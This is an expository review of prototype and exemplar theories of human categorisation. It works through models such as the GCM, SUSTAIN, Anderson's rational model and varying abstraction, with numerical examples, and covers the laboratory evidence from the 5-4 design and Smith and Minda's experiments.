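| Unseen prototype | 1.22 | 3.31 |
| New distortion | 0.53 | 2.19 |

These totals reproduce the order that experimenters found. The prototype has a higher total than new distortions at both sensitivities, but a higher total than the studied patterns only when sensitivity is low. The number of members also matters, because with three studied distortions instead of nine, the studied ones still have a higher total than the prototype at c = 1 (1.49 to 1.10).

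Prototype theorists had also pointed to the faster forgetting of old patterns. Medin and Schaffer treat forgetting as a loss of distinctiveness, which raises every sₘ. In the GCM this corresponds to a lower c. In their six-item example, raising every sₘ from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers accuracy from 91% to 69% on the new pattern 1000 and from 90% to 66% on the studied pattern 0011. (They print 91% and 63% for 0011, but their formula gives 90% and 66%.) Much of the evidence for a studied item's category comes from the exact match with its own memory. When memories become less distinct, that match counts for less, and the item's resemblance to members of the other category counts for more.

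This explanation assumes the blurring, and Medin and Schaffer left open whether the memories themselves fade or people forget which features to attend to. But it is enough to show that the experiments are not evidence for averaging. Reed had already noted in 1972 that almost every model predicts good performance on prototypes, so experimenters have to design their categories specially to tell the models apart.

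### The burden of storage

Medin and Schaffer's exemplar theory allows memory to be incomplete, so people need not store a full record of every chair they see. Someone who attends mostly to the first two features might store 1110 as 111?, where the question mark stands for a value she never encoded or cannot retrieve. She also need not compute a new item's similarity to every stored item, because seeing it automatically brings similar ones to mind. Medin and Schaffer also considered the possibility that people answer from the first item they retrieve.

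These replies make the theory more plausible but less distinct from prototype theory. Two members both stored as 111? share one entry in memory, and an entry that represents several members is close to being a summary. Medin and Schaffer admitted that they had not specified how people learn and store exemplars.

A person could store every case, including accidents and mislabelled ones, and still generalise well. Jäkel and colleagues (2008) show that the GCM is closely related to kernel logistic regression, a machine-learning method that also predicts from similarity to stored cases. Statisticians keep such methods from following individual cases too closely by using regularisation, which penalises overly complicated solutions, and the same techniques fit easily into exemplar models.

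A more damaging result concerns how exemplars accumulate. Nosofsky, Kruschke and McKinley (1992), in *Combining Exemplar-Based Category Representations and Connectionist Learning Rules*, discuss an experiment by Gluck and Bower in which 25% of the items belonged to category A and 75% to category B. One feature occurred in 60% of the As and 20% of the Bs. It therefore appeared equally often with each category (0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15), so an item with this feature had a 50% chance of being an A, but people put the chance well above that.

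The context model cannot produce such an answer, because the probability it predicts for category A is at most 50%. The prediction is 50% if items without the feature have a similarity of 0 to the item being classified, since they then have no effect. At any higher similarity they do count, and because most of them are Bs, they lower the prediction. At a similarity of 0.3 it is 35%.

Nosofsky, Kruschke and McKinley kept the exemplars but changed how the model learns. In their network, feedback adjusts the links between exemplars and categories in proportion to the learner's error, instead of by the same amount each time. Features therefore compete, and a feature that predicts the common category poorly ends up with a stronger link to the rare one. Only this network accounted for all the main findings in their two experiments. A network that linked single features to categories failed in one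 experiment, and the plain context model failed in the other. The evidence therefore supports the idea that people remember individual category members, but not that their memory merely counts them.

### Retrieval without awareness

People who sort rocks or dot patterns do not usually feel that they are consulting dozens of earlier examples, and exemplar theorists do not assume that they do. But Ashby and Rosedahl object that no known memory system stores such detailed memories unconsciously. Memory for facts, which they consider the nearest match, is conscious.

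Evidence from amnesia strengthens the objection. Patients with damage to the medial temporal lobe, the region around the hippocampus, have trouble remembering new facts and events, but most studies find that they learn categories normally. Ashby and Rosedahl cite a difficult task that took hundreds of trials. One patient came back for a second day with no conscious memory of the first, and began slightly better than the healthy person who also returned. This compares only two people, and a handful of other studies did find impaired category learning.

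A weaker memory may be enough to explain the pattern. In *Dissociations Between Categorization and Recognition in Amnesic and Normal Individuals*, Nosofsky and Zaki (1998) proposed that amnesic patients have the same single memory as everyone else, but with lower sensitivity. Nosofsky and Zaki tested people after varying delays to reduce their sensitivity, and the results closely matched those of Knowlton and Squire's 1993 study of amnesic patients and healthy people.

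The idealised dot patterns illustrate why this could work. At c = 2, a studied pattern has 2.8 times the summed similarity of a new distortion, so the two are easy to tell apart. At c = 0.5, the ratio is 1.1, and recognising the old pattern is nearly impossible. But a new distortion still has six times the summed similarity of an unrelated pattern at distance 5 from every member. Someone with poor memory could therefore tell members from non-members while barely recognising the patterns they had studied.

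Ashby and Rosedahl instead keep the GCM's formula but drop the retrieval. They place category learning in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives input from most of the cortex. Their model has many sensory units, each of which responds most to one particular item and less to items further from it, along the same curve as Shepard's rule. Every unit connects to two striatal cells (or groups of cells), one for each answer. After a correct "A", the brain chemical dopamine strengthens each unit's connection to the A cell in proportion to how strongly that unit responded.

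Suppose a learner has answered correctly once for each member in the running example. The unit tuned to 10.5, an item she has never seen, responded to the A at 10 with a strength of 0.61 and hardly at all to the As at 1, 2 and 3. Its connections to the A and B cells are therefore proportional to 0.61 and 0.12, the summed similarities in the table. When 10.5 appears, its unit drives both cells through these connections, random noise is added, and the stronger signal determines the answer. With the right kind of noise, the probability of "A" is again 83%. The learner did all the adding during training, and 10.5 now prompts an urge to answer "A" without any memory of the member at 10.

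The exact proof needs some assumptions that Ashby and Rosedahl consider biologically unreasonable, such as that errors do not change any connections. They therefore simulated a version without these assumptions on four category structures from Nosofsky's 1986 experiments. After training, its predictions shared between 95.5% and 99.9% of their variance with those of the exact version.

Their model also explains findings about timing that the GCM does not address. When people must combine features that are hard to put into words, they learn almost nothing if feedback arrives 2.5 seconds or more after they answer. Delays of up to ten seconds make no difference when a simple verbal rule is enough. Dopamine can strengthen a connection only within a short time of its use, so a striatal account predicts that delayed feedback will disrupt the first kind of learning.

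The two versions make the same predictions about choices, so every good fit of the GCM to choice data supports both. Such fits are evidence that people's answers follow summed similarity to past category members, but not that people retrieve those members. Evidence for retrieval has to come from other judgements, such as recognition.

### Classification and concepts

In *Is there an exemplar theory of concepts?*, Murphy (2016) accepts that exemplars matter in some judgements and in category-learning experiments, but argues that nobody has proposed an exemplar explanation for a number of important findings about concepts, and that for some of them it is hard to see how one would work. Murphy therefore concludes that exemplar theory covers certain tasks but is not a theory of concepts in the broad sense.

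The GCM takes a set of labelled items and returns the probability of a label, which leaves other uses of concepts open. It does not explain how someone who has never seen a purple banana, and so has none to retrieve from memory, understands the phrase at once. People also know that terriers are dogs and dogs are animals, but the GCM does not specify whether their exemplars of "animal" are particular terriers, terriers in general or dogs. *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain* (Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar, 2020) tests the GCM on photographs of rocks, which answers the charge that it works only for artificial stimuli, but the task is still to label items.

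Some researchers have extended exemplar theory from labelling to word meaning. Jones (2018) describes a small but growing group of models that store only particular episodes of a word's use. A general meaning emerges when the word triggers retrieval of many episodes together, much as the prototype's advantage emerges from summed similarity. These models partly answer Murphy's complaint because they apply exemplar theory to something other than sorting. Prototype theory is not clearly broader in scope. Machery argues that no current theory, including prototype theory, explains all the known findings about concepts.

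Murphy also distinguishes exemplar effects, in which a particular remembered case influences a judgement, from the theory that concepts consist of such cases. Barsalou (2016), in *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends*, adds that a summary of a category can produce these effects if it records which features occur together, such as "large" and "wooden" in spoons.

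## Models between one prototype and every exemplar

A summary of spoons that records "large" together with "wooden", and "small" together with "metal", in effect describes two average spoons, and a summary could describe five in the same way. People might therefore store a category as a single point in feature space (the prototype model), as all the members they remember (the exemplar model), or as a few points, which lies between the two. Zubek and Kuncheva (2018), in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology*, conclude that the number of stored points is the only technical difference between the two models.

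In the running example, category A has members at 1, 2, 3 and 10, and B has members at 6, 7 and 8. Suppose a learner stores the first three members of A as their average, 2, keeps 10 separate, and stores B as its average, 7. Each stored point stands for a cluster, a group of items with a single summary. With c and γ at 1 and every cluster counting equally, item 10.5 has a similarity of exp(−0.5) + exp(−8.5) = 0.607 to A and exp(−3.5) = 0.030 to B. The probability of "A" is 0.607 / 0.637, or 95%.

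| Item | "A" with one prototype each | "A" with clusters at 2 and 10 (A) and 7 (B) | "A" in the GCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (member of A) | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 (member of A) | 95% | 99% | 98% |
| 4 (new) | 95% | 73% | 73% |
| 5 (new) | 73% | 29% | 28% |
| 6 (member of B) | 27% | 9% | 6% |
| 7 (member of B) | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| 10 (member of A) | 5% | 95% | 83% |
| 10.5 (new) | 5% | 95% | 83% |

For items 1 to 7, storing three points gives almost the same answers as storing all seven members. The GCM gives less certain answers for items 10 and 10.5 because the B at 8 is fairly close to both, whereas averaging the B members into one point moves that evidence back to 7. The figures also depend on how the clusters are weighted. If each cluster is weighted by its share of the category's members, the cluster at 10 has a weight of only a quarter, and the probability for item 10.5 drops to 83%, which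 happens to match the GCM's figure.

There is a statistical reason to prefer a model between the extremes. In *Rational approximations to rational models*, Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro (2010) explain that a person who learns a category has to estimate where in feature space its members tend to fall. A prototype model assumes one distribution centred on the average, while an exemplar model centres a small distribution on each remembered member and adds them together. A single distribution is too simple for spoons, but a model with many distributions may fit chance features of the examples it learned from and so generalise badly.

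### Adding a cluster after a mistake

A learner who stores a few clusters must determine how many to use. The SUSTAIN model (Love, Medin and Gureckis, 2004) starts with one cluster, placed on the first item, and adds another only when the existing ones lead to a mistake.

When a new item arrives, the model computes how strongly each cluster responds to it. On each dimension, the response falls exponentially with distance from the cluster, as in Shepard's rule. The model then averages the responses over the dimensions, giving more weight to those that have proved consistent within clusters. Because it averages, one large mismatch can't rule out a cluster, whereas it can rule out an exemplar in the GCM, which multiplies across dimensions. Only the cluster with the strongest response predicts the category, and its output is weaker if other clusters responded almost as strongly.

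The learner then hears the right answer. If the prediction was correct, the winning cluster moves slightly towards the item, so it gradually settles among its members. If the prediction was wrong, the model adds a new cluster at the item's exact position. Love and colleagues give the example of a learner with one cluster for small birds and another for four-legged mammals. A bat is closer to the birds, so the model predicts "bird". After the correction to "mammal", the model adds a cluster for the bat and classifies the next bat correctly. Without feedback, the model adds a cluster whenever the strongest response falls below a threshold.

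Suppose the items of the running example arrive in the order 2, 7, 1, 3, 8, 6, 10, and a winning cluster moves a tenth of the way towards its item, roughly the rate in the published fits. The first cluster, at 2, wrongly predicts "A" for item 7, so the model adds a B cluster there. Items 1 and 3 join the first cluster and items 8 and 6 join the second, which leaves the clusters at 2.01 and 6.99. Item 10 is nearest to the B cluster, so the model wrongly predicts "B" and adds an A cluster at 10. The result is almost identical to the three-point version in the table.

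The result is messier if the items arrive in the order 10, 3, 2, 1, 7, 6, 8, with all four As before any B. The first cluster is the only one while the As are presented, so it predicts each of them correctly, and its position moves to 7.8, among the Bs. The model recovers on a second pass through the items but ends up with five clusters, one of which never wins again. Human learners are also sensitive to order, so Love and colleagues do not consider this a flaw in the model.

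Computer scientists had developed a similar method much earlier. Hart's 1968 method goes through the training items and stores one only if the items already stored would misclassify it. Zubek and Kuncheva compare it with Wilson's 1972 method, which deletes every item that its nearest neighbours would misclassify. In the running example, Hart's method always keeps the A at 10, whereas Wilson's, with three neighbours, deletes it. Zubek and Kuncheva liken Hart's method to exemplar theory and Wilson's to prototype theory.

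Love and colleagues applied SUSTAIN to six problems that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins devised in 1961. Each problem divides the same eight figures, which have one of two shapes, sizes and colours, into two groups of four. People learn fastest when a single feature decides the group. The next easiest problem depends on two features jointly, as when black triangles and white squares belong to the same group. Three problems that involve all three features but have partial regularities take longer, and a problem with no regularity takes longest. SUSTAIN reproduces this order, usually with two, four, six and eight clusters for the four levels of difficulty. In the second-easiest problem the two groups have identical averages, so a model with one prototype per category cannot learn it.

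Because mistakes determine where clusters go, the same items can produce different clusters when the learner's task changes. People who see a category label and predict a missing feature tend to learn what is typical of each category, whereas people who predict the label learn what separates the categories. SUSTAIN reproduces this difference. In a 1983 study by Medin and colleagues, which used photographs of nine faces, people needed an average of 7.1 rounds to learn a first name for each face, but 9.7 to sort the faces under two surnames. In many models, sorting items can never be harder than telling them all apart. SUSTAIN can account for the result if each face also has a feature of its own, which is a reasonable assumption about faces.

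### Joining a cluster or starting one

Anderson's rational model of categorisation (1991) also builds clusters one item at a time, but it does so by weighing probabilities instead of waiting for a mistake. Before considering the new item's features, the model assigns these chances:

P(join cluster k) = κMₖ / (1 − κ + κn)

P(start a new cluster) = (1 − κ) / (1 − κ + κn)

Here n is the number of items so far, Mₖ is the number in cluster k, and κ is the coupling probability, the chance that any two items belong to the same cluster. New items are more likely to join larger clusters, and new clusters become rarer as n grows. At κ = 0 every item has its own cluster, as in an exemplar model. At κ = 1 all items share one cluster, whatever their categories.

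The model multiplies each chance by the probability that such a cluster would contain an item with these features. A common choice for a yes-or-no feature is (m + 1) / (M + 2), where m of the cluster's M members share the item's value. This gives ½ for a new, empty cluster. The model treats the category label as one more feature.

Suppose a learner has one cluster of three small, winged animals labelled "bird" and another of three large, wingless ones labelled "mammal", and κ is 0.5. The learner then sees a bat labelled "mammal". The bird cluster matches the bat's size and wings but not its label, so the probability of the bat's features in that cluster is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. The probability is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 in the mammal cluster and 0.5³ = 0.125 in a new cluster. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities of 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7 and rescaling gives 63% for the bird cluster,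 16% for the mammal cluster and 21% for a new cluster. The learner therefore puts the bat in the bird cluster despite its label. If κ is 0.2, a new cluster is most probable, at 51% against 39% for the bird cluster.

In both cases the model would still classify a second bat as a bird with a probability of nearly two thirds, because its prediction is a weighted average over all clusters. SUSTAIN uses only the winning cluster and would classify the bat as a mammal. Love and colleagues cite experiments by Murphy, Ross and others in which people who predicted a missing feature used only the most likely category. This favours SUSTAIN's method, although an ideal statistician would use all the clusters.

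An ideal statistician would consider every way of grouping the items, but ten items allow 115,975 groupings. Anderson therefore had the model place each item in its most probable cluster and never move it. Sanborn and colleagues object that this shortcut makes the outcome depend heavily on the order of the items, although the underlying probabilities do not. If the model then fails to match people, the fault could lie in the theory or in the shortcut. Sanborn and colleagues tried other approximations, and a very simple one described people's judgements well. Like Anderson's, it keeps only one grouping, but it assigns each item to a cluster at random, in proportion to the clusters' probabilities.

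### How much people abstract

The varying abstraction model, which Vanpaemel and Storms developed with colleagues, makes no assumptions about learning. Researchers list the ways of dividing each category's members into clusters, represent each cluster by its average, and look for the division that best predicts people's answers. The running example allows 15 divisions of A and 5 of B, which gives 75 models. A model's predictions depend on which members are grouped together as well as on the number of clusters. For instance, a cluster of 3 and 10 would have an average of 6.5, which falls among the members of B.

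Vanpaemel and Navarro (2007), in *Representational Shifts During Category Learning*, applied this method to Smith and Minda's data, which had suggested that people switch from prototypes to exemplars as they learn. With the larger categories, the best model had two clusters early in training, one per category, and twelve of a possible fourteen by the end. The number rose steadily, so the apparent switch came from comparing only the pure prototype and pure exemplar models. Vanpaemel and Navarro tested 49 of the 769,129 possible models for these categories. With the smaller categories they tested all 225, and the pure prototype model fitted badly even early on, when other highly abstract models did well.

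*Abstraction and model evaluation in category learning* (2010) extended the method to thirty published data sets. Most showed no evidence of abstraction when the only options were one prototype or all exemplars, but evidence appeared once partial abstraction was an option. A set of models that includes these two extremes will always contain one that fits at least as well as either, so a better fit alone is weak evidence for partial abstraction. *Abstraction and Generalization* tests the intermediate models more strictly by comparing how well models generalise. An exemplar model with adjusted sensitivity (c) and the varying abstraction model both performed well on categories that call for different amounts of abstraction. This would be expected if lowering c has some of the same effect as merging category members.

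In *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026) propose that people learn the categories that have the most mutual information with the features of what they encounter, meaning the categories whose membership best predicts those features. They also assume that people arrange categories in a hierarchy. Their program, a version of Fisher's Cobweb (1987), stores both specific and general representations in one tree. Nodes at the bottom hold individual items, and each higher node records how often every feature value occurs among the items below it. A new item starts at the top and moves down. At each branch, the program puts the item in an existing node, creates a node for it, merges two nodes or splits one, whichever yields the most mutual information. To classify an item, the program combines the predictions of up to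 100 nodes, giving more weight to those that fit the item better.

The bottom nodes act like exemplars and the higher ones like prototypes. In a simulation of Smith and Minda's experiment, the program at first misclassified the exceptional words, improved little on them for several stages, and then got them right. MacLellan and colleagues chose a value of the parameter α that produced this shift. α is the number of imaginary observations added to every feature value. A node that contains one item gives the item's own value of a yes-or-no feature a probability of (1 + α) / (1 + 2α), which is 92% at α = 0.1 but only 60% at α = 2. A large α therefore makes single items poor predictors and favours big categories. At α = 2 the shift came late in training, while below 0.6 the program had no trouble with the exceptions even at the first stage. MacLellan and colleagues used 1, 0.1 and 2 for three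 different sets of experiments, so the theory can produce a shift but does not yet predict when it should occur.

Earlier evidence for Cobweb's flexibility is slight. Lian, Varma and MacLellan's *Cobweb* (2024) compared two items from an experiment by Medin and Schaffer. Exemplar theory predicts that people will classify the first item more accurately, and prototype theory favours the second. Cobweb's bottom nodes gave the first item an advantage of 1.5 percentage points, and its higher nodes gave the second an advantage of about one point. People classified the first item more accurately by ten points.

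### Rules, exceptions and separate systems

All of these models compare items by similarity. In RULEX, short for "rule plus exception", which Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley published in 1994, the learner instead starts by looking for a rule about a single feature. If no such rule sorts every item, she memorises the exceptions or tries more complicated rules. In the running example, she might adopt the rule that anything below 4.5 is an A and everything else is a B, and remember 10 as an exception. If the exception covers only 10, she will call 10.5 a B. If it also covers items close to 10, she may call 10.5 an A, but she is then using similarity as well as a rule.

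Love and colleagues see a close relationship between RULEX and SUSTAIN. When SUSTAIN attends to one dimension and has one cluster for each category, it behaves as if it followed a rule, and any clusters it adds later act as exceptions. But experiments suggest that people switch between ways of classifying. According to the review *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization*, people use rules when items are easy to confuse, such as lines of slightly different lengths, and exemplars when items are distinct. It proposes that people begin with rules, gradually learn which features tell the items apart, and can then store items as exemplars and do without the rules.

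Some theorists go further and assign the two methods to separate learning systems in the brain. One system learns rules that people can put into words, and the other learns by similarity without their awareness. This view fits the finding that delayed feedback disrupts learning only for categories that are hard to describe. This finding does not separate prototypes from exemplars, however, since Zubek and Kuncheva place both in the unconscious system. In *A Neural Network Model of the Effect of Prior Experience with Regularities*, Roark, Plaut and Holt raise a difficulty for dual-system theories in which a category's structure determines which system learns it. Researchers describe that structure using the physical dimensions they varied, and usually assume that learners perceive the same ones. If learners don't, a category that seems to need a combination of features might have a simple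 rule in the dimensions they do perceive.

The philosopher Edouard Machery draws a more radical conclusion from this variety in *Doing without Concepts* (2009). He argues that people often have a prototype, a set of exemplars and a theory (knowledge of causes and explanations) of the same category, and use them in different tasks. In his view, these three have so little in common that "concept" does not name a single kind of thing about which psychologists could discover general truths, so they should stop using the word. His argument depends on prototypes and exemplars being different in kind. If SUSTAIN is right, one process produces both, and they differ only in how many items a cluster combines. Causal knowledge would still be separate, because none of the cluster models represents why birds have wings.

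### Memorisers that seem to abstract

Researchers also disagree about whether people learn the general pattern or the individual items first. Jian and Manning (2026) studied this question in language by tracking GPT-2 small, a language model, through its training. The model's next-word predictions began to differ between verbs like "give" and verbs like "go" about 50 training steps before they differed much among verbs of the same class. A simple word-counting program showed the opposite order, so Jian and Manning concluded that the language model learns abstractions first.

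Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, show that this order can arise without any abstraction. They simulated learners that store information about 71 artificial verbs in two classes and estimate which words follow each verb only from that verb's own occurrences. Nothing learnt about one verb affects another. With a vocabulary of V words, a learner that has seen a verb n times estimates the probability of a following word as

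(count + k) / (n + kV)

where k is the number of imaginary occurrences the learner starts with for each word. With 1,000 words and k = 0.01, a single occurrence raises the word's estimated probability to 9%. With k = 1, it raises it to 0.2%. When k was 0.1 or less, differences between individual verbs appeared first in about 99% of the runs. At k = 1, differences between the classes appeared first in 70%.

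The tests explain this. Jian and Manning detected differences within a class by measuring whether verbs were further apart than a fixed amount, but they detected differences between classes by checking whether a verb was closer to its own class than to the other. A large k keeps all the verbs close together for a long time, which delays the detection of differences within a class but not between classes. The order therefore shows how strongly single observations affect a learner, and it doesn't settle whether a language model learns abstractions first. The simulations used invented word frequencies and two verb classes, where Jian and Manning studied four, and they concern verbs in language learning, not the sorting of objects. The simulated learners are also simpler than the GCM, which, unlike them, generalises from one item to another.

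Houghton and Kapatsinski also doubt that the distinction between abstract and item-specific knowledge is well defined for distributed representations, in which the same set of numbers encodes many items. Learning how "give" behaves partly means learning what it shares with "sell", and there may be no clear boundary between knowledge of the verb and knowledge of its class. The objection is weaker for models that store separate points, because their clusters can be counted. But the count describes the model, and people's brains may hold categories in a form more like distributed representations.

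## Laboratory tests of the two theories

Experimenters can test the two theories by choosing items that people would sort one way if they had stored an average of a category's members and another way if they had stored the members themselves. They need this indirect test because they cannot observe how a person's memory represents a category such as granite or birds.

### Items on which the models disagree

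Medin and Schaffer designed their 1978 experiments around such items. In the first experiment, 32 volunteers learnt to sort six cards, each showing a figure that varied in form, size, colour and position. With each feature coded as 1 or 0, category A contained 1111, 1010 and 0101, and category B contained 0000, 1011 and 0100. The volunteers then sorted the same cards mixed with transfer items, new cards on which they got no feedback. Two of the new cards were 0111 and its opposite, 1000.

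On every feature, a 1 is twice as common in A as in B, and a 0 is twice as common in B. In a prototype model, 0111 is therefore as good an A as 1000 is a B, however people divide their attention among the features. The context model gives more weight to similar training cards. The card 0111 differs by one feature from two As and from no B, whereas 1000 differs by one feature from one B and one A. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3, the model puts 0111 in A 75% of the time and 1000 in B only 58% of the time. The volunteers' answers and confidence ratings did favour A for 0111 more strongly than B for 1000. The result was the same for two other pairs of opposites, and it held straight after learning, a week later, and with the training cards laid out on the table.

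A general preference for one of the two answers could produce the same pattern. A prototype theorist could also object that these six cards hardly make up proper categories, because no weighted sum of features sorts them. Medin and Schaffer dealt with both points in their next experiment. Psychologists call its structure the 5-4 design, because A has five cards and B has four. A weighted sum that ignores the second feature and counts the others equally sorts all nine cards.

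For each card, the table gives the number of features it shares with the most typical combination of its category (1111 for A and 0000 for B), the number of training cards that differ from it by one feature, and the average number of errors that 32 new volunteers made while learning it.

| Card | Features shared with 1111 or 0000 | Close neighbours in its own category | Close neighbours in the other category | Average errors |
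|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 (A) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4.9 |
| 1010 (A) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 1011 (A) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 1101 (A) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4.8 |
| 0111 (A) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 1100 (B) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 0110 (B) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5.2 |
| 0001 (B) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 0000 (B) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3.1 |

The critical cards are 1110 and 1010. They differ only on the second feature, where three of the five As and two of the four Bs have a 1. A 1 there slightly favours A, so the prototype model cannot predict more errors on 1110 than on 1010, whatever its attention weights. With every mismatch at 0.3, the context model predicts 71% correct answers for 1110 and 85% for 1010. The volunteers did make more errors on 1110. The rest of the table also fits the context model, since the four cards with no close neighbour in the other category were the easiest.

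The evidence is weaker once people have finished learning. In the transfer test the volunteers classified 1010 correctly 88% of the time and 1110 78%, but their ratings of the two cards did not differ reliably. Medin and Schaffer repeated the experiment with simple drawings of faces. People averaged 5.5 errors on 1110 and 4.2 on 1010, and the difference was reliable only among the 14 of 32 who mastered the task. Afterwards people got both faces right 97% of the time.

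### Comparing fits

A comparison of two cards uses only a small part of the data. To use all of it, researchers fit each model by searching for the attention weights, sensitivity and other parameters that bring its predictions closest to people's answers, then compare the remaining errors. Medin and Schaffer did this for the 5-4 cards with the context model and with a general model that adds up evidence from separate features, of which the prototype model is a special case. For the order of difficulty in learning, the context model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the results, against 0.81 for the general model. In the transfer test the two models were nearly equal, at 0.81 and 0.79.

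For the transfer test, the additive model had an extra parameter for memory of particular training cards. Extra parameters matter because a more flexible model can fit better merely by following chance variation in the data. Researchers therefore often add a penalty. A common measure, the Bayesian information criterion, is

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

where L is the probability that the fitted model gives to people's actual answers, k is the number of free parameters and n is the number of answers. The model with the lower score wins. An additional parameter lowers the score only if it makes the data more than √n times as probable, which is 7.5 times for 56 answers and 25 times for 640. A rival measure, Akaike's criterion, charges 2 for each parameter regardless of n, so the data need only become 2.7 times as probable. The same data can thus favour different models under different penalties.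 Neither measure takes account of the fact that two models with equally many parameters can differ greatly in the range of results they can produce.

Dunn, Nosofsky and colleagues fitted 27 models to people's answers on categories that required combining features. The strategy a person seemed to use depended strongly on which models were compared, the kind of data and the model-selection method. Adding transfer items without feedback made it easier to tell the models apart.

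### Prototypes early, exceptions late

The 5-4 design is open to Smith and Minda's objection that small, poorly separated categories and long training favour memorisation. They measured separation as the average number of features shared by members of the same category, divided by the average number shared by members of opposite categories. This ratio was about 1.3 in typical studies and 1.8 (3.88 / 2.12) for their own six-letter nonsense words, with seven words per category.

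Students sorted the 14 words for 560 trials, with feedback. Smith and Minda fitted both models to each student separately in each block of 56 trials. They had found earlier that averaging over students hides individual patterns and puts the prototype model at a disadvantage. In their prototype model, accuracy rises linearly with the proportion of letters a word shares with its prototype. A student who guesses a fifth of the time and attends equally to all the letters would correctly sort 77% of the words with five typical letters (0.1 + 0.8 × 5/6). Their exemplar model was the GCM with γ fixed at 1 and the same allowance for guessing.

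The table shows the remaining error, the sum of the squared differences between predicted and observed proportions, so smaller numbers mean a better fit. Only the non-separable versions contain exceptions, which are items that share more letters with the other category's prototype than with their own.

| Categories | Trials | Prototype model | Exemplar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven words each, non-separable | First 168 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
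| Seven words each, non-separable | Last 168 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Seven words each, separable | Last 168 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Four words each, non-separable | Last 168 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Four words each, separable | Last 168 | 0.69 | 0.12 |

The prototype model was better early on for the large non-separable categories. For the large separable ones, it had an early advantage in a shorter version of the experiment (0.46 against 0.54) but not in this one. With four words per category and a separation of only 1.2, it had no advantage at any stage. Size and separation changed together, so we cannot tell from these experiments which mattered.

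The students' performance on the exceptions is more informative than the average fits. For more than 200 trials, students misclassified the exceptions in the large categories about as reliably as they classified the ordinary words correctly, despite being corrected many times. No setting of the exemplar model reproduced this. When Smith and Minda set it to match the poor performance on exceptions, it predicted accuracy on the prototypes that was 19 points too low. When they set it to match performance on the prototypes, it predicted accuracy on the exceptions that was 44 points too high. After the students later mastered the exceptions, no setting of the prototype model matched their performance.

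Smith and Minda also tested whether such small differences in fit were meaningful. They simulated 500 learners who followed the prototype model and 500 who followed the exemplar model, then fitted both models to all 1,000. The prototype model fitted the prototype learners better by 0.07, about the same margin as for the real students early in the shorter experiment. The students' early answers therefore resembled those of a group in which everyone relied on a prototype. But the simulation included only these two kinds of learner, so it could not show whether a different exemplar model would have fitted as well.

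### Prototypes with rote memory

Smith and Minda then questioned the 5-4 design itself. In *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model* (2000) they reanalysed thirty data sets collected with it over 20 years and reported in eight articles. They argued that the exemplar model fitted these data better than the plain prototype model only because people do better on the cards they trained on, an effect the plain prototype model cannot reproduce. Other models fitted equally well once they could reproduce this effect. Smith and Minda also reported that the advantage of 1010 over 1110 did not appear in the data as a whole.

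They proposed instead that people combine prototypes with rote memory. Someone who recognises a card gives the answer she learnt for it, and she uses the prototypes for any other card. Unlike in exemplar theory, a memorised card does not affect how she classifies similar cards. In the running example, with A at 1, 2, 3 and 10 and B at 6, 7 and 8, people can learn that 10 is an A under both accounts. Rote memory does not apply to the new item 10.5, so their account relies on the prototypes and gives A only a 5% chance, whereas the GCM gives it 83%.

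In a comment the same year, Nosofsky objected that several of the thirty data sets did not really have the 5-4 structure. In six of them, for example, people had first trained on the typical value of each single feature. Vanpaemel, Pattyn and Storms took this into account in *Yet Another Look at Thirty Categorization Results*, where they compared all 780 versions of the varying abstraction model for these categories, including the pure prototype and exemplar models. Every version had the same five free parameters, so penalising the number of parameters would not have changed their ranking.

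The exemplar model had the best average rank over the thirty data sets, although it came first in only two of them. The prototype model ranked 155th on average and never came first. Without the doubtful data sets, the exemplar model still had the best average rank and the prototype model fell to 305th. Instructing people to use a prototype or a rule did not change this result. In the two data sets from early in learning, the exemplar model ranked 5th and the prototype model 640th, which agrees with Smith and Minda's finding that small categories show no early prototype advantage. The prototype model did well only in the three data sets in which people answered against a deadline, where it ranked second and the exemplar model 81st.

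These rankings counter the criticism that exemplar theory had succeeded only against a weak rival. They don't settle the question of rote memory, because none of the 780 models combines a prototype with memorised labels that have no effect on how similar items are classified.

### The dispute over response scaling

In 2002, Nosofsky and Zaki argued that Smith and Minda's exemplar model had failed because it lacked the response-scaling parameter γ, and that the early prototype advantage disappears once γ can vary. With γ fixed at 1, the model predicts that a person whose memories favour A by 84 to 16 will answer "A" 84% of the time, but people often answer more consistently than that.

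The words *gafuzi* and *wysezo* show how γ helps. Both belong to category A, *gafuzi* as its prototype and *wysezo* as its exception. If the student attends equally to all six letters and each mismatched letter halves similarity, the summed similarities of *gafuzi* are 3.53 to A and 0.67 to B, and those of *wysezo* are 1.30 to A and 1.81 to B. The GCM then predicts the following accuracies.

| Similarity multiplier per mismatched letter | γ | *gafuzi* (prototype) | *wysezo* (exception) |
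|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 84% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 94% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 99% | 27% |

At γ = 1, the model can classify the prototype almost perfectly only if the memories are made more distinct, as in the second row. But the model then also classifies the exception correctly, because the exception is similar mainly to its own stored memory. Smith and Minda found this conflict in their exemplar model. Raising γ instead strengthens the model's preference for whichever category already has the larger summed similarity. The model then classifies the prototype correctly with near certainty and puts the exception in the wrong category even more often, which matches the students' early answers.

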